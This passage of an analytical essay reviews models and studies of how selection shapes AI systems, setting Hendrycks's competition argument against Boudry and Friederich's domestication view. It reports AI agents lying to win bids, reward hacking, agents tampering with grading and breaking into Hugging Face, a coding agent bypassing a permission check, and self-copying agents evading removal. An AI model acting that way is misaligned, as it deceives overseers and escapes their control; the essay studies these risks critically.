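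High fitness also means only that people give a program a lot of computing power, which it may not deserve. Harris shows that if the expected benefit to people is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, that benefit converges to its value at $f^*$, which could be small. Even a high average benefit would not rule out a disaster, because if one program in a million is dangerous and ten million are running, ten of them are dangerous.

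The situation is worse if fitness has no upper limit, because each new program can be so much fitter than the last that it outnumbers all earlier programs, including the locked copies. Most of its successors may be useless or harmful. Average fitness can then grow without limit while bad programs make up a large part of every generation. Harris therefore suggests keeping fitness bounded.

### Capability plus deception

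To study deception, Harris splits every program into two parts, one for its real capability and one for how it misleads evaluators. Its fitness is the sum

$$f = f_C + f_D.$$

The two parts also evolve independently, so a deceptive program is just as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With locking and bounded fitness, both parts then converge to their highest reachable values. If capability can add at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 2, the highest total is 12, and a population can average nearly 12 only if nearly all its members are close to the maximum in both.

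When an honest program earns the full 10 points for capability, an equally capable deceptive program earns 12, a 20 percent advantage. Starting from one percent of the population, deceptive programs would need 26 generations to exceed half. If capability could earn 100 points, the same 2 points for deception would give an advantage of only 2 percent, and the spread would take about 233 generations. Deception therefore spreads more slowly among very capable systems when its points are added to those for capability. If deception instead multiplied a program's score by 1.2, its advantage would stay at 20 percent however capable the programs became.

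The assumption that capability and deception are independent matters more than the assumption that their contributions to fitness add. Independence lets a program combine any reachable level of capability with any reachable level of deception, so it doesn't have to trade one for the other. Suppose instead that a program has 10 units of effort to divide between them, and that each unit earns one point if spent on capability and $k$ points if spent on deception. The fittest program is then honest and spends all its effort on capability if $k$ is below 1, and spends it all on deception if $k$ is above 1. With diminishing returns on both, it would spend some effort on each.

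The risk of discovery also connects the two parts, through two opposing effects that Harris's model leaves out. If evaluators cut off every deceiver they catch, the deceptive program in the example does better than the honest one only when its chance of being caught is below one in six. With 100 points of capability, that threshold falls to about one in fifty, because a more capable program loses more when caught. But more capable programs are probably also better at deceiving and harder to catch.

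The model also leaves out strategy. The programs don't respond to one another or to what people do, and the evaluators never get better at judging them. Harris acknowledges these limits and adds that a tree can't represent developers merging two systems or reusing part of an old one.

### Agents that learn to win bids

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with agents that do adapt to results. They wrote 50 scenarios in which language-model agents compete for a contract, each with a private profile of its actual abilities. GPT-4o plays the client and chooses a winner from the agents' statements alone. A second copy of GPT-4o, which can see the profiles, records the false claims. After a session, the agent reflects on how it went and rewrites its own instructions.

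Even with no instructions about deception, the agents became more deceptive as they became more successful. Averaged over six models, the win rate rose from 6 to 37 percent, and the share of turns containing a false claim rose from 48 to 63 percent.

This fits Harris's assumption that misleading a judge is advantageous, but is only weak evidence for it. The agents had already lied in 88 percent of sessions before the revision and won almost nothing, so something besides lying must have improved. Permission to deceive raised the share of GPT-5's turns that contained falsehoods from 64 to 78 percent, but its win rate rose only from 6 to 8 percent.

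Agents steered towards honesty could also win, and Gemini did so every time. But the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi under this steering, and fewer than four from agents without it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a truly honest bidder would have done. It also covers only one revision rather than many generations, and clients never found out whether the winner could do the job.

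### Would objective scores help?

Harris's main advice is to decide which systems reproduce by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, and not by human judgement. If no person judges the systems, being able to mislead people gives them no advantage. Harris says this would not eliminate reward hacking. GenProg's empty list passed a fully automatic test, and making the scoring more objective would not have exposed it.

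Reward hacking may also bring deception back. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which models trained to exploit coding tests then misbehaved in unrelated safety tasks. If this is common, selection on an automatic score could increase deception as a correlated response, even though the score never rewarded deceiving people. Reward-seeking is a related danger, since Højmark and colleagues expect almost any scoring rule to reward it.

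Brennan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 involving about 1,200 agents, each given a cybersecurity task in an isolated environment. The agents discovered a software registry that all of them could reach and used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. They also found that some agents refused to take part or helped others at no benefit to themselves. Nobody has established how the agents came to behave in these ways, so the incident can't show that selection on scores was the cause.

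An objective score can also leave out something important. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check. The workaround earns a high score, the agent stores it as a reusable skill, and a later model trained on the agent's work learns it too. An evaluator that counts only finished tasks will keep favouring such changes. The paper recommends making security checks part of the selection itself so that an unsafe shortcut isn't selected, but this works only for shortcuts someone has thought to check for.

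### Eicher's populations of beliefs

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates what happens when selectors can't see the quality they care about. Each simulated model holds a fixed number of "beliefs". A belief has a true value, $v$, which is its real effect on the world, and an alignment signal, $a$, which is its effect on the test score. The correlation between the two is $\rho$. A belief is deceptive if it does harm but scores well, even though nothing in the simulation tries to mislead anyone.

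A model's fitness $F$ is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions activate. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to $e^{\beta F}$, where $\beta$ is the selection pressure, so true value has no direct effect on reproduction. At $\beta = 5$, a model that scores 0.2 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

If $v$ and $a$ follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

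$$R = \frac14 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

With no correlation, 25 percent of beliefs have a positive signal but are harmful. For $\rho = 0.5$ the arcsine is $\pi/6$, so the share is $\frac14 - \frac1{12}$, or 16.7 percent. For $\rho = 0.8$ it is 10.2 percent. Half of all beliefs have a positive signal, so a third of those are harmful at a correlation of 0.5 and about a fifth at 0.8.

Eicher builds up the simulation in five levels:

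| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | A single bell-shaped spread of beliefs, with exact copying; the sweeps change $\rho$ or $\beta$ |
| 1 | Changes to $\rho$ and $\beta$ together |
| 2 | Three clusters of beliefs: benign, neutral and deceptive |
| 3 | Mutation, and questions that bring similar beliefs into play |
| 4 | Tests with different coverage or overlap, tests that change, and evaluators that improve |

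At level 0, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 1 lowers the final deceptive share from 35 percent to zero and raises the final true value from about zero to 0.40. Selection pressure changes how fast the population settles but has little effect on its final state.

Exact copying only spreads models that already exist. *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, an earlier write-up of the simulations, lists populations of 300 models with 50 beliefs each. The average signal of 50 beliefs has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the best of 300 models should be about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.41. The final scores in Eicher's paper are between 0.39 and 0.43, so a hundred generations of selection achieve about as much as testing the first generation once and copying the winner.

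The deceptive share alone is a poor measure of harm, because it can also rise while the population gets better. At $\rho = 0.5$ it starts at 17 percent and ends between 19 and 21 percent, but average true value rises from zero to about 0.2. Selection favours whatever scores well, and at this correlation most of what scores well is beneficial.

At level 2, the test can't distinguish the benign and deceptive clusters because both have an average signal of 0.7, even though their average true values are 0.7 and −0.7, respectively. Adding mutation at level 3 raises scores but not true value. At the highest selection pressure, the final score is 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. Yet with mutation, final true value falls from −0.058 to −0.083 as selection pressure increases, which an evaluator who saw only the scores would miss.

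### The rise from 0.1 to 0.318

In one of Eicher's more alarming results, the deceptive cluster starts at a proportion of 0.1 and the final deceptive ratio is 0.318. These numbers measure different things, so they don't show a threefold increase. The first is the size of one cluster. The second counts every belief with a negative value and a positive signal, whichever cluster it came from, and the clusters overlap.

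The earlier write-up gives the settings needed to calculate the starting ratio on the same basis as the final one. Within each cluster, the standard deviation is 0.5 for value and 0.3 for signal. The deceptive cluster has a weight of 0.1 and the other two have weights of 0.3 each, so the deceptive cluster makes up one seventh of the total.

| Cluster | Share of all beliefs | Deceptive beliefs within it | Contribution to the ratio |
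|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 43% | 8% | 0.03 |
| Neutral | 43% | 31% | 0.13 |
| Deceptive | 14% | 91% | 0.13 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.30 |

If the published runs used these settings, the ratio rose from about 0.30 to 0.318. By the same calculation, it rises from 0.52 to 0.553 when the deceptive cluster has a weight of 0.5. Selection may well have increased deception slightly, but most of the deception was present from the start. Nearly half of the starting ratio comes from the neutral cluster, where many of the "deceptive" beliefs do only mild harm.

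### Better detection, changing tests and mutation

At level 4, Eicher compares several changes with a baseline. When evaluators get steadily better at detecting harmful beliefs, the deceptive share falls by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fall by 0.101. Adding new questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs has no significant effect on scores and lowers true value by 0.060. Of the scenarios Eicher tried, only combining both changes with mutation reduces deception without a loss of fitness. The deceptive share falls by 8.7 points, true value rises by 0.122, and scores hardly change.

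Eicher concludes that the combination significantly improved all three measures, including fitness, but the results don't show this. Fitness changed by −0.006, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about 55 percent of comparisons.

Scores should fall when better detection leads evaluators to stop giving credit for harmful beliefs, just as they would if an examiner stopped accepting wrong answers. Eicher calls this drop "economically destructive", but it does economic harm only if customers or investors rely on the score and don't notice that the test has become harder.

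The paper also describes the combined result as a synergy, in which each measure makes up for the weaknesses of the others. A simpler explanation for the test scores is that mutation may just have offset the drop caused by stricter evaluation. Mutation alone raised scores by 0.150, better detection lowered them by 0.101, and changing the tests raised them by 0.010. These effects add up to a gain of 0.059, more than the combination achieved.

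Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it's unclear which ones the reduction in deception depends on. In the earlier write-up, the combined scenario also had a higher target for evaluator accuracy (a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.9), more frequent updates and a different kind of test. If the published version kept these differences, they may explain some of its success.

### When the reward varies

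In Harris's model, a program's fitness never changes. Brennan and colleagues instead study copies of an agent when the choice that people reward varies between generations. Each copy can either complete a task or obey a rule of conduct. In their example, people reward the task in 80 percent of generations and good conduct in 20 percent. Within a generation, people reward the same choice in every copy, and only copies that made that choice reproduce.

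A line whose members always choose the task dies out the first time people reward conduct. The line that grows fastest in the long run divides its copies in the same proportions as the rewards, with 80 percent choosing the task and 20 percent obeying the rule. If every successful copy leaves two descendants, this line grows by a factor of

$$2 \times 0.8^{0.8} \times 0.2^{0.2} \approx 1.21$$

per generation. A line split 90 to 10 grows by 1.16, and one split evenly doesn't grow at all.

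The model implies that occasional audits may not be enough to eliminate deception. Suppose people audited one generation in five, with only honest systems reproducing in those generations and only deceptive ones in the rest. Selection would then favour lines in which four fifths of the copies deceive, and would remove deception completely only if people never rewarded it. These proportions depend on the all-or-nothing rewards, and Brennan and colleagues show that the best split can change when failure is less than fatal.

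They also consider agents that learn what people reward and pass this on to their copies. Suppose an agent has seen people reward conduct 90 times and the task 10 times in some kind of situation, and chooses in those proportions. Ten more rounds that reward only the task would raise its rate of violations from 10 to 18 percent, and 80 such rounds in total would raise it to 50 percent. An agent that forgets its older experience would change faster. Experience wouldn't weaken a built-in prohibition in this way, but it also couldn't correct a mistaken one.

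## Who controls reproduction: bred AI and AI evolving in the open

In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power each program gets, and in the model by Brennan and colleagues, people's rewards determine which agents reproduce. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether people will keep control of such decisions. Some expect people to lose that control because of competition. Others think people control AI's reproduction at least as closely as a dog breeder controls a kennel, and can use that control to keep AI docile.

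### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks expects people to lose control gradually. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between armies will weaken the measures that keep AI safe, so natural selection will largely determine which systems spread.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour.
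4. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour helps its own information spread at the expense of others. The word doesn't imply a motive. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again, but no lion intends to spread its genes. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. Even an accounting program that replaces bookkeepers because it makes fewer mistakes would qualify, though its owner could switch it off at any time. The conclusion that selection favours selfish AIs is alarming only if selection also favours things like deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

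Hendrycks also gives reasons to expect this, and they don't depend on AI systems wanting anything. An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will do better whenever breaking the law undetected is advantageous. A system built into a company's daily operations is harder to remove than one that runs separately, so the company is more likely to keep it when making cuts.

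The second premise rests on how organisations behave under pressure. Staff check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months without an error the checks look like a waste of money, and rivals that have dropped them move faster. Hendrycks thinks AI has already become less safe in this way. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas developers of large language models have discovered some of their models' abilities only after releasing them.

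Competitors may even give up control knowingly. Hendrycks imagines military leaders who believe that giving their AI more autonomy carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, but that refusing means certain defeat. If autonomy would otherwise prevent defeat, accepting the risk is rational for them as long as losing control would be less than ten times as bad as losing the war. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their country may well believe that it would be, even if the rest of the world would not.

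Animals do sometimes help one another, and Hendrycks considers whether the same causes could make AI kind to people. One cause is kinship. A gene for helping relatives can spread when

$$r\,b > c,$$

where $r$ is the relatedness between helper and recipient, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient and $c$ is the cost to the helper. Giving up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more pays off, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 1. (Hendrycks states the inequality backwards, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) People and AI systems share no ancestry, so $r$ is about zero and no benefit to people would be large enough. AI systems with a common origin might favour one another instead.

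Animals also help those who can help them in return, but people may have little to offer a much more capable AI. A very intelligent AI might discover that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks says that relying on this requires assuming that reason can discover moral truths, that these truths are good for humans, and that the AI would act on them.

### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks's argument changes the meaning of "natural selection" between premises. In the first premise, the term covers any process that meets the conditions, including dog breeding. The third premise is plausible only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Hendrycks sets the difference aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it determines which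 traits will evolve.

They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. It places populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions measure how closely a process resembles the clearest cases of evolution by natural selection. Several of these matter for AI:

- **Accuracy of copying.** Offspring must closely resemble their parents, but with occasional errors. Most computer viruses copy themselves without any variation, so they spread but don't evolve.
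- **Smoothness.** In the clearest cases, a small inherited change usually makes a small difference to success, so a population can improve gradually. Engineers can redesign a whole system at once.
- **Causes of success.** Variants should succeed because of their own characteristics and not because of luck.
- **Lines of descent.** Animals inherit mainly from their parents, while AI companies also borrow from competitors.

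Boudry and Friederich add another dimension, how far an intelligent agent directs the process, and they think it is the most important. It ranges from a bacterium evolving in soil to a product that engineers design, test and revise for a purpose they understand. They put current AI closer to the engineered end, because GPT-5 came from developers' decisions, not from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

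Boudry and Friederich argue only that the result of domesticating AI depends on what the breeders want, so selfishness isn't the default. People have bred most dogs to be meek, but they have bred some to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. Boudry and Friederich therefore don't claim that domesticated AI must be safe.

An intelligent AI might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness, but Boudry and Friederich argue that this can't explain where the selfishness came from, because an AI with a reason to hide selfishness must already be selfish. Natural selection could be the cause only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and the developers never managed to select against it. Boudry and Friederich see no good reason to expect that.

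Ofria's self-copying programs are a partial counterexample. They had no motives to hide, yet they evolved to pass a test meant to stop fast copying. But these programs did their own copying, so any that copied quickly and undetected left more descendants. When a company does the copying, a tendency to copy itself gives a language model no such advantage unless it also improves the model's results.

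### Airliners and reactors

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition must make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed poor security and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

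Hendrycks also uses aviation, but to argue for regulation. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in twenty years under an agency that must approve new aircraft before they fly. Both readings fit the facts, because airlines have competed under strict rules. The example shows that competition and safety are compatible, but not that competition would make AI companies safer without similar rules.

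Crashes are also unusually easy to learn from because everyone hears about them, investigators can usually find the cause, and the victims include the airline's own customers. If an AI slowly made its users dependent on it, or harmed people who had never bought it, customers would have less reason to leave. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has so many uses that regulators may not foresee every way it can fail, and that engineers understand reactors far better than neural networks. They compare AI developers to early plant breeders, who knew nothing of genes and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. In their view, this makes accidents more likely but doesn't make selection blind.

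### When AI becomes evolvable

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with a paper on evolvable AI, which they define as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. To evolve, the systems must multiply, pass on their characteristics, vary in ways their descendants inherit, and differ in success because of those variations. It also matters whether they can obtain what they need to reproduce, such as computing power.

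None of this requires human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain but manipulates the mammals it infects. Müller and colleagues therefore think that general intelligence matters less than whether AI is complex enough to evolve further complexity by itself. Any population that copies itself efficiently will eventually compete with people for shared resources.

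Their distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios largely matches Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. They illustrate the ecosystem scenario with experiments in digital evolution, including Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray created. Programs in Tierra copied themselves inside a computer's memory, with copying errors supplying the variation, and competed for space and processing time without anyone scoring them.

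Shorter programs that copied themselves faster spread first, according to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*. Then parasites appeared, which could reproduce only by using other programs. Parasitism was an advantage because a program that used another's copying instructions did not need its own. Hyper-parasites and programs with defences against parasites followed. Later, some programs recombined their code and cooperated. Ray had not specified any of these behaviours.

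Tierra supports the claim that selfish behaviour can evolve without intelligence or intent. It is weaker evidence of how soon this could happen to AI agents on the internet. Its programs were tiny and needed only memory and processor time, which the experimenter supplied. A large language model needs expensive hardware, whose owner may notice unauthorised use.

### Why breeding might fail

Müller and colleagues also think people could lose control while still acting as breeders. Farmers have mostly selected for traits like milk yield or coat colour, which don't affect their ability to control the animals. AI developers select for intelligence, and a more intelligent system is better at deceiving them and escaping. Controllability could therefore decline as a correlated response, even if every developer wants to preserve it.

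The biologists are also concerned that attempts to control self-copying AI could favour whatever variants escape control. In the same way, antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones, and pesticides do the same to insects.

Suppose a million agents are copying themselves on other people's computers, and their numbers double every week. At the end of each week, defenders remove 99 percent of the ordinary agents. Ten agents have a variation that makes them harder to find, so defenders remove only 40 percent of that type. Each week the number of ordinary agents changes by a factor of 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, and the number of harder-to-find agents by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

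| Week | Ordinary agents | Elusive agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 12 |
| 2 | 400 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 0 | 62 |
| 50 | 0 | 91,000 |

For the first three weeks, the clean-up looks very successful. By the time the defenders see the number of agents rising again, their method no longer works on most of them.

Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be central and complete. The example suggests that less than complete control would be enough in some cases. Defenders who removed just over half of the elusive agents each week would make that type die out too. But the share they must remove rises steeply as the agents copy themselves faster. If the agents doubled every day, they would multiply 128-fold in a week, and a weekly clean-up would have to remove more than 99.2 percent of each type. Defenders would also have to find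 a way to counter every new variant before it spread, so preventing the first release is much easier.

### Boudry's answer

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is a long reply to the paper. The magazine Quillette published a version as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and in July the journal that had published the paper printed a condensed version as a commentary.

Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks AI is further from it than Müller and colleagues suggest. They describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem scenario because its agents rewrite their own code in an open-ended search. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that decide which agents become parents. Agent 114 got a perfect score on a test for a fault it still had. This doesn't refute Boudry's point, but it shows that people can choose the test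 and still not get the trait they want.

Boudry responds to the worry that intelligence will erode control by arguing that people have been improving chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. In this view, a desire for dominance or survival must come either from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs are a weak comparison, though, because they contain no information about people, computers or their own situation. The o3 experiment also suggests that unwanted tendencies can arise in other ways. The model became more likely to follow its grader against its users within one training run, although nobody had programmed it to do so. This tendency affects how far developers can trust their own tests, even though it isn't a desire to survive.

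Boudry doesn't think AI will stay domesticated forever, because someone will probably release self-copying AI eventually, by accident or on purpose, and it would be hard to eradicate. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe, and adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while AI depends on people as parasites depend on hosts. At present it does, since people run the power stations and chip factories. AI that could maintain its own hardware would be more like a competitor, and competitors can drive other species extinct. Boudry acknowledges that our ancestors wiped out many large animals, but argues that feral AI would face domesticated AI on the human side, not just slow-witted prey. How well that defence would work depends on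 which side had the more capable systems and whether the domesticated ones were as loyal as they seemed.

A reader commenting on the essay makes a different point in Boudry's favour. Feral dogs still wag their tails and tend to be less hostile to people than wolves are, because they descend from animals that people bred. AI that escaped would also start with the traits its developers had given it. Selection could later remove those traits, but only if they reduced the number of copies of the AI.

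### What testing behaviour can miss

Müller and colleagues replied in the same journal in July. They repeated that breeding can go wrong because people can test only what an AI does, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures.

Suppose a model fails disastrously once in every million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 1 percent chance of revealing the fault, but users who give the model 100 million tasks will see about a hundred failures. If the developer compares this model with a flawless one on the same test, the two will usually score the same, so selecting the higher scorer will rarely remove the fault.

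Boudry returned to the argument in *What Does AI Want?*, accepting that this kind of selection carries some risk but noting that all breeders worked this way until recently. This precedent is less reassuring for AI than for dogs. A dog with a rare violent streak can hurt only a few people, and its littermates may not share the fault. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so one undetected fault can be present in millions of copies at once.

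The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say a deceptive AI can gain leverage over people, whether it learned to deceive in training or evolved to do so. Boudry thinks language models only appear deceptive, because they continue stories as their training text suggests. A moth whose wings mimic something else also needs no intentions, but its genes benefit when the trick works. Boudry says a deployed language model gets no comparable benefit, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

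That is true of a single conversation that nobody uses for training or evaluation, but not when a laboratory looks at how candidate models behave to decide which one to release or build on. In that case, a misleading answer can affect which weights the laboratory copies, much as a moth's markings affect which genes survive. Boudry also says that developers select against deception by retraining models that show it. They can do this only for deception they notice.

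Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by breaking into other computers. They say this self-copying is not yet a result of evolution but makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

Since nobody knows how close that transition is, they appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against grave harm. Boudry distrusts the principle because it tends to leave out the harm of doing without a new technology. For example, several countries suspended a Covid vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. These positions are compatible because such a ban would sacrifice few of AI's benefits, whereas stopping AI development would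 sacrifice many.

### Cases between breeding and the wild

Control over reproduction can mean making the variants, deciding which ones to copy, or being able to end a lineage. A party often has only some of these powers.

| Case | Who makes the variants | Who decides what to copy | Can anyone end the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's private model | Its developers | The company | Yes |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents | A program applying tests that people chose | Yes |
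| A model that anyone can download | Anyone | Each user | Probably not |
| A model that users refuse to give up | Its developers | The company, under pressure | Yes, at a cost |
| An AI that designs its successor | The AI | Whoever allocates the computing power | Yes, while people allocate it |
| Tierra | Nobody; they arise from copying errors | Nobody | Yes, by stopping the program |
| Agents spreading across the internet | The agents, or copying errors | Nobody | Perhaps not |

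Whether selection is blind is a separate question from whether people can stop it. Tierra is an ecosystem by the biologists' definition, but it was harmless because Ray could stop it. A downloadable model still has human breeders, but none of them can recall it.

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy, fine-tune or merge them. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming, because so many people and companies influence which versions spread. Even if the original developer selected for docility, others may select for engagement, evading filters or usefulness in attacks.

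Boudry answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties without central direction, and dogs became so diverse because their owners wanted different things. Boudry thinks this variety makes it less likely that all AI will evolve towards the same selfish type.

Diversity may have the opposite effect on traits that appeal to everyone. If ten groups of users each want a different skill but all prefer a model that flatters them, each skill is an advantage in one group and flattery is an advantage in all ten. Reward-seeking was favoured for the same reason in the earlier example of varied training. Diversity also offers no protection against a dangerous line that only a few people want, just as a dog breeder who stops breeding for a trait can't prevent other breeders from continuing.

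Users who rely on a model may keep it in service when the company wants to retire it. Hendrycks expects selection to favour systems that make themselves hard to replace, for instance by becoming necessary to their users' work or well-being. Boudry compares products bred for engagement to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. The harm is real, but it comes from people seeking profit, not from blind evolution.

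The comparison fits a company that sets out to create dependence better than one that just keeps whichever version has the most loyal users and never asks why they are loyal. In the second case, people still decide which version to keep, but no one chooses the trait, as in Darwin's unconscious selection. A version that discourages its users from seeing friends could be selected even though nobody wanted that. The company has a financial reason not to look for the cause. If it does look, it can correct the mistake, and its control of the weights makes that far easier than it would be with a feral population.

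Keeping an old model running is also not reproduction, unless later models inherit something from it.

Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI planning its own improvements would not be undergoing blind selection, because it could foresee the results and choose among them. They doubt that a superintelligent system would leave its development to such a clumsy process. They may be right, but this removes the reason for comparing AI with dogs. Dogs are docile because human breeders wanted them to be, and an AI that plans its successors' traits may want something else.

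Hendrycks adds that the systems least restricted by their designers would change fastest and drift furthest from what people intended. Even if people still allocate the computing power, as in Harris's model, they have less control if they can't understand what the AI has designed and must rely on its test results or the AI's own explanation.

### Proposals to govern AI reproduction

Müller and colleagues want people to control which AI systems replicate and what they inherit, and to change what selection favours. They would treat fine-tuned versions, merged models and adapters as genetic material.

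Rana and Singh consider the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but too vague for a regulator to apply. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that asks whether a system, together with the software around it, has:

1. the ability to start new copies of itself without human help;
2. prompts, memories, tools, code or other features that persist from one version to the next;
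3. ways to vary, such as rewriting its code, fine-tuning or merging;
4. something that selects among the variants, such as test scores, popularity, profit or success at evading removal;
5. access to its surroundings, for instance through a browser, cloud computing or a robot.

A chatbot whose weights never change might have the last of these and little else. An agent that rewrites its own instructions and keeps the successful changes has at least three of them. Rana and Singh cite one such agent, Continual Harness, which can revise its prompt, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run. If it could also start new copies of itself, it would come much closer to forming a lineage, even if its language model were no more capable than the chatbot's.

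The proposed rules would allow the release of powerful agents only under specific conditions. Agents could not acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke, and independent logs would record high-risk actions. Developers would also have to show that the system still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. Together with lineage records, these rules would let an investigator trace a fault to its source and find the other versions that inherited it.

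Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but none of their release conditions specifies a number. Regulators could try to measure the average number of surviving copies that each copy produces. As with an infectious disease, a population grows if this number is above one and shrinks if it is below. In the example of the elusive agents, it was 1.2 per week. A test in a closed network could estimate it, though an agent might reproduce more or less successfully on the open internet. Revocable signatures would do little to control open-weight models, because people can run downloaded weights on software that ignores the signature.

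An AI system can make people worse off even when humans fully control its reproduction. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how well each line of AI reproduces separately from how people are doing by some independent standard, such as their autonomy. If companies copy the assistants that save the most time, and their staff gradually lose the ability to check the work, the assistants' fitness rises while the staff's control falls. A regulator who tracked only safety incidents or sales might see no problem until the staff needed to take over.

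The same distinction matters for hopes that humans and AI might merge their interests. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers whether the two could become parts of a new, larger unit of selection, as once-independent cells became parts of animals. That would tie their reproductive success together, but a cell doesn't control the animal whose fate it shares, and *Evolutionary AI Control* points out that people could still lose their autonomy.

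Hendrycks suggests that cooperating AI systems could restrain any that seek too much power, as groups of people have restrained would-be tyrants. Boudry likewise expects docile AI to hunt down feral AI. Hendrycks warns that this defense would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, or if the systems colluded against people. Hendrycks advises against granting AI rights for the next several decades, because rights could prevent people from deleting dangerous AI lineages. Withholding rights raises a moral problem if some of those systems can suffer, so Hendrycks also wants developers to avoid building AI that can.

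Another option is to slow down AI that helps build its successor, for example by requiring laboratories to wait 90 days before letting a new model work on the next one.

In evolutionary terms, the wait lengthens a generation. A laboratory that would otherwise produce a new generation every 90 days would produce about two a year instead of about four. The wait gives evaluators time to examine a model before it influences its descendants, though it doesn't change which traits selection favours. A fault that appears once in a million tasks is much easier to find in three months of heavy use than in a short test. The time would be wasted if evaluators only repeated tests the model had already passed.

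A voluntary waiting period would also tend to favour laboratories that ignored it, for the same reason that Godfrey-Smith's fast-dividing organisms take over. A legal requirement would prevent this within a country, but it wouldn't bind laboratories in countries without such a law.
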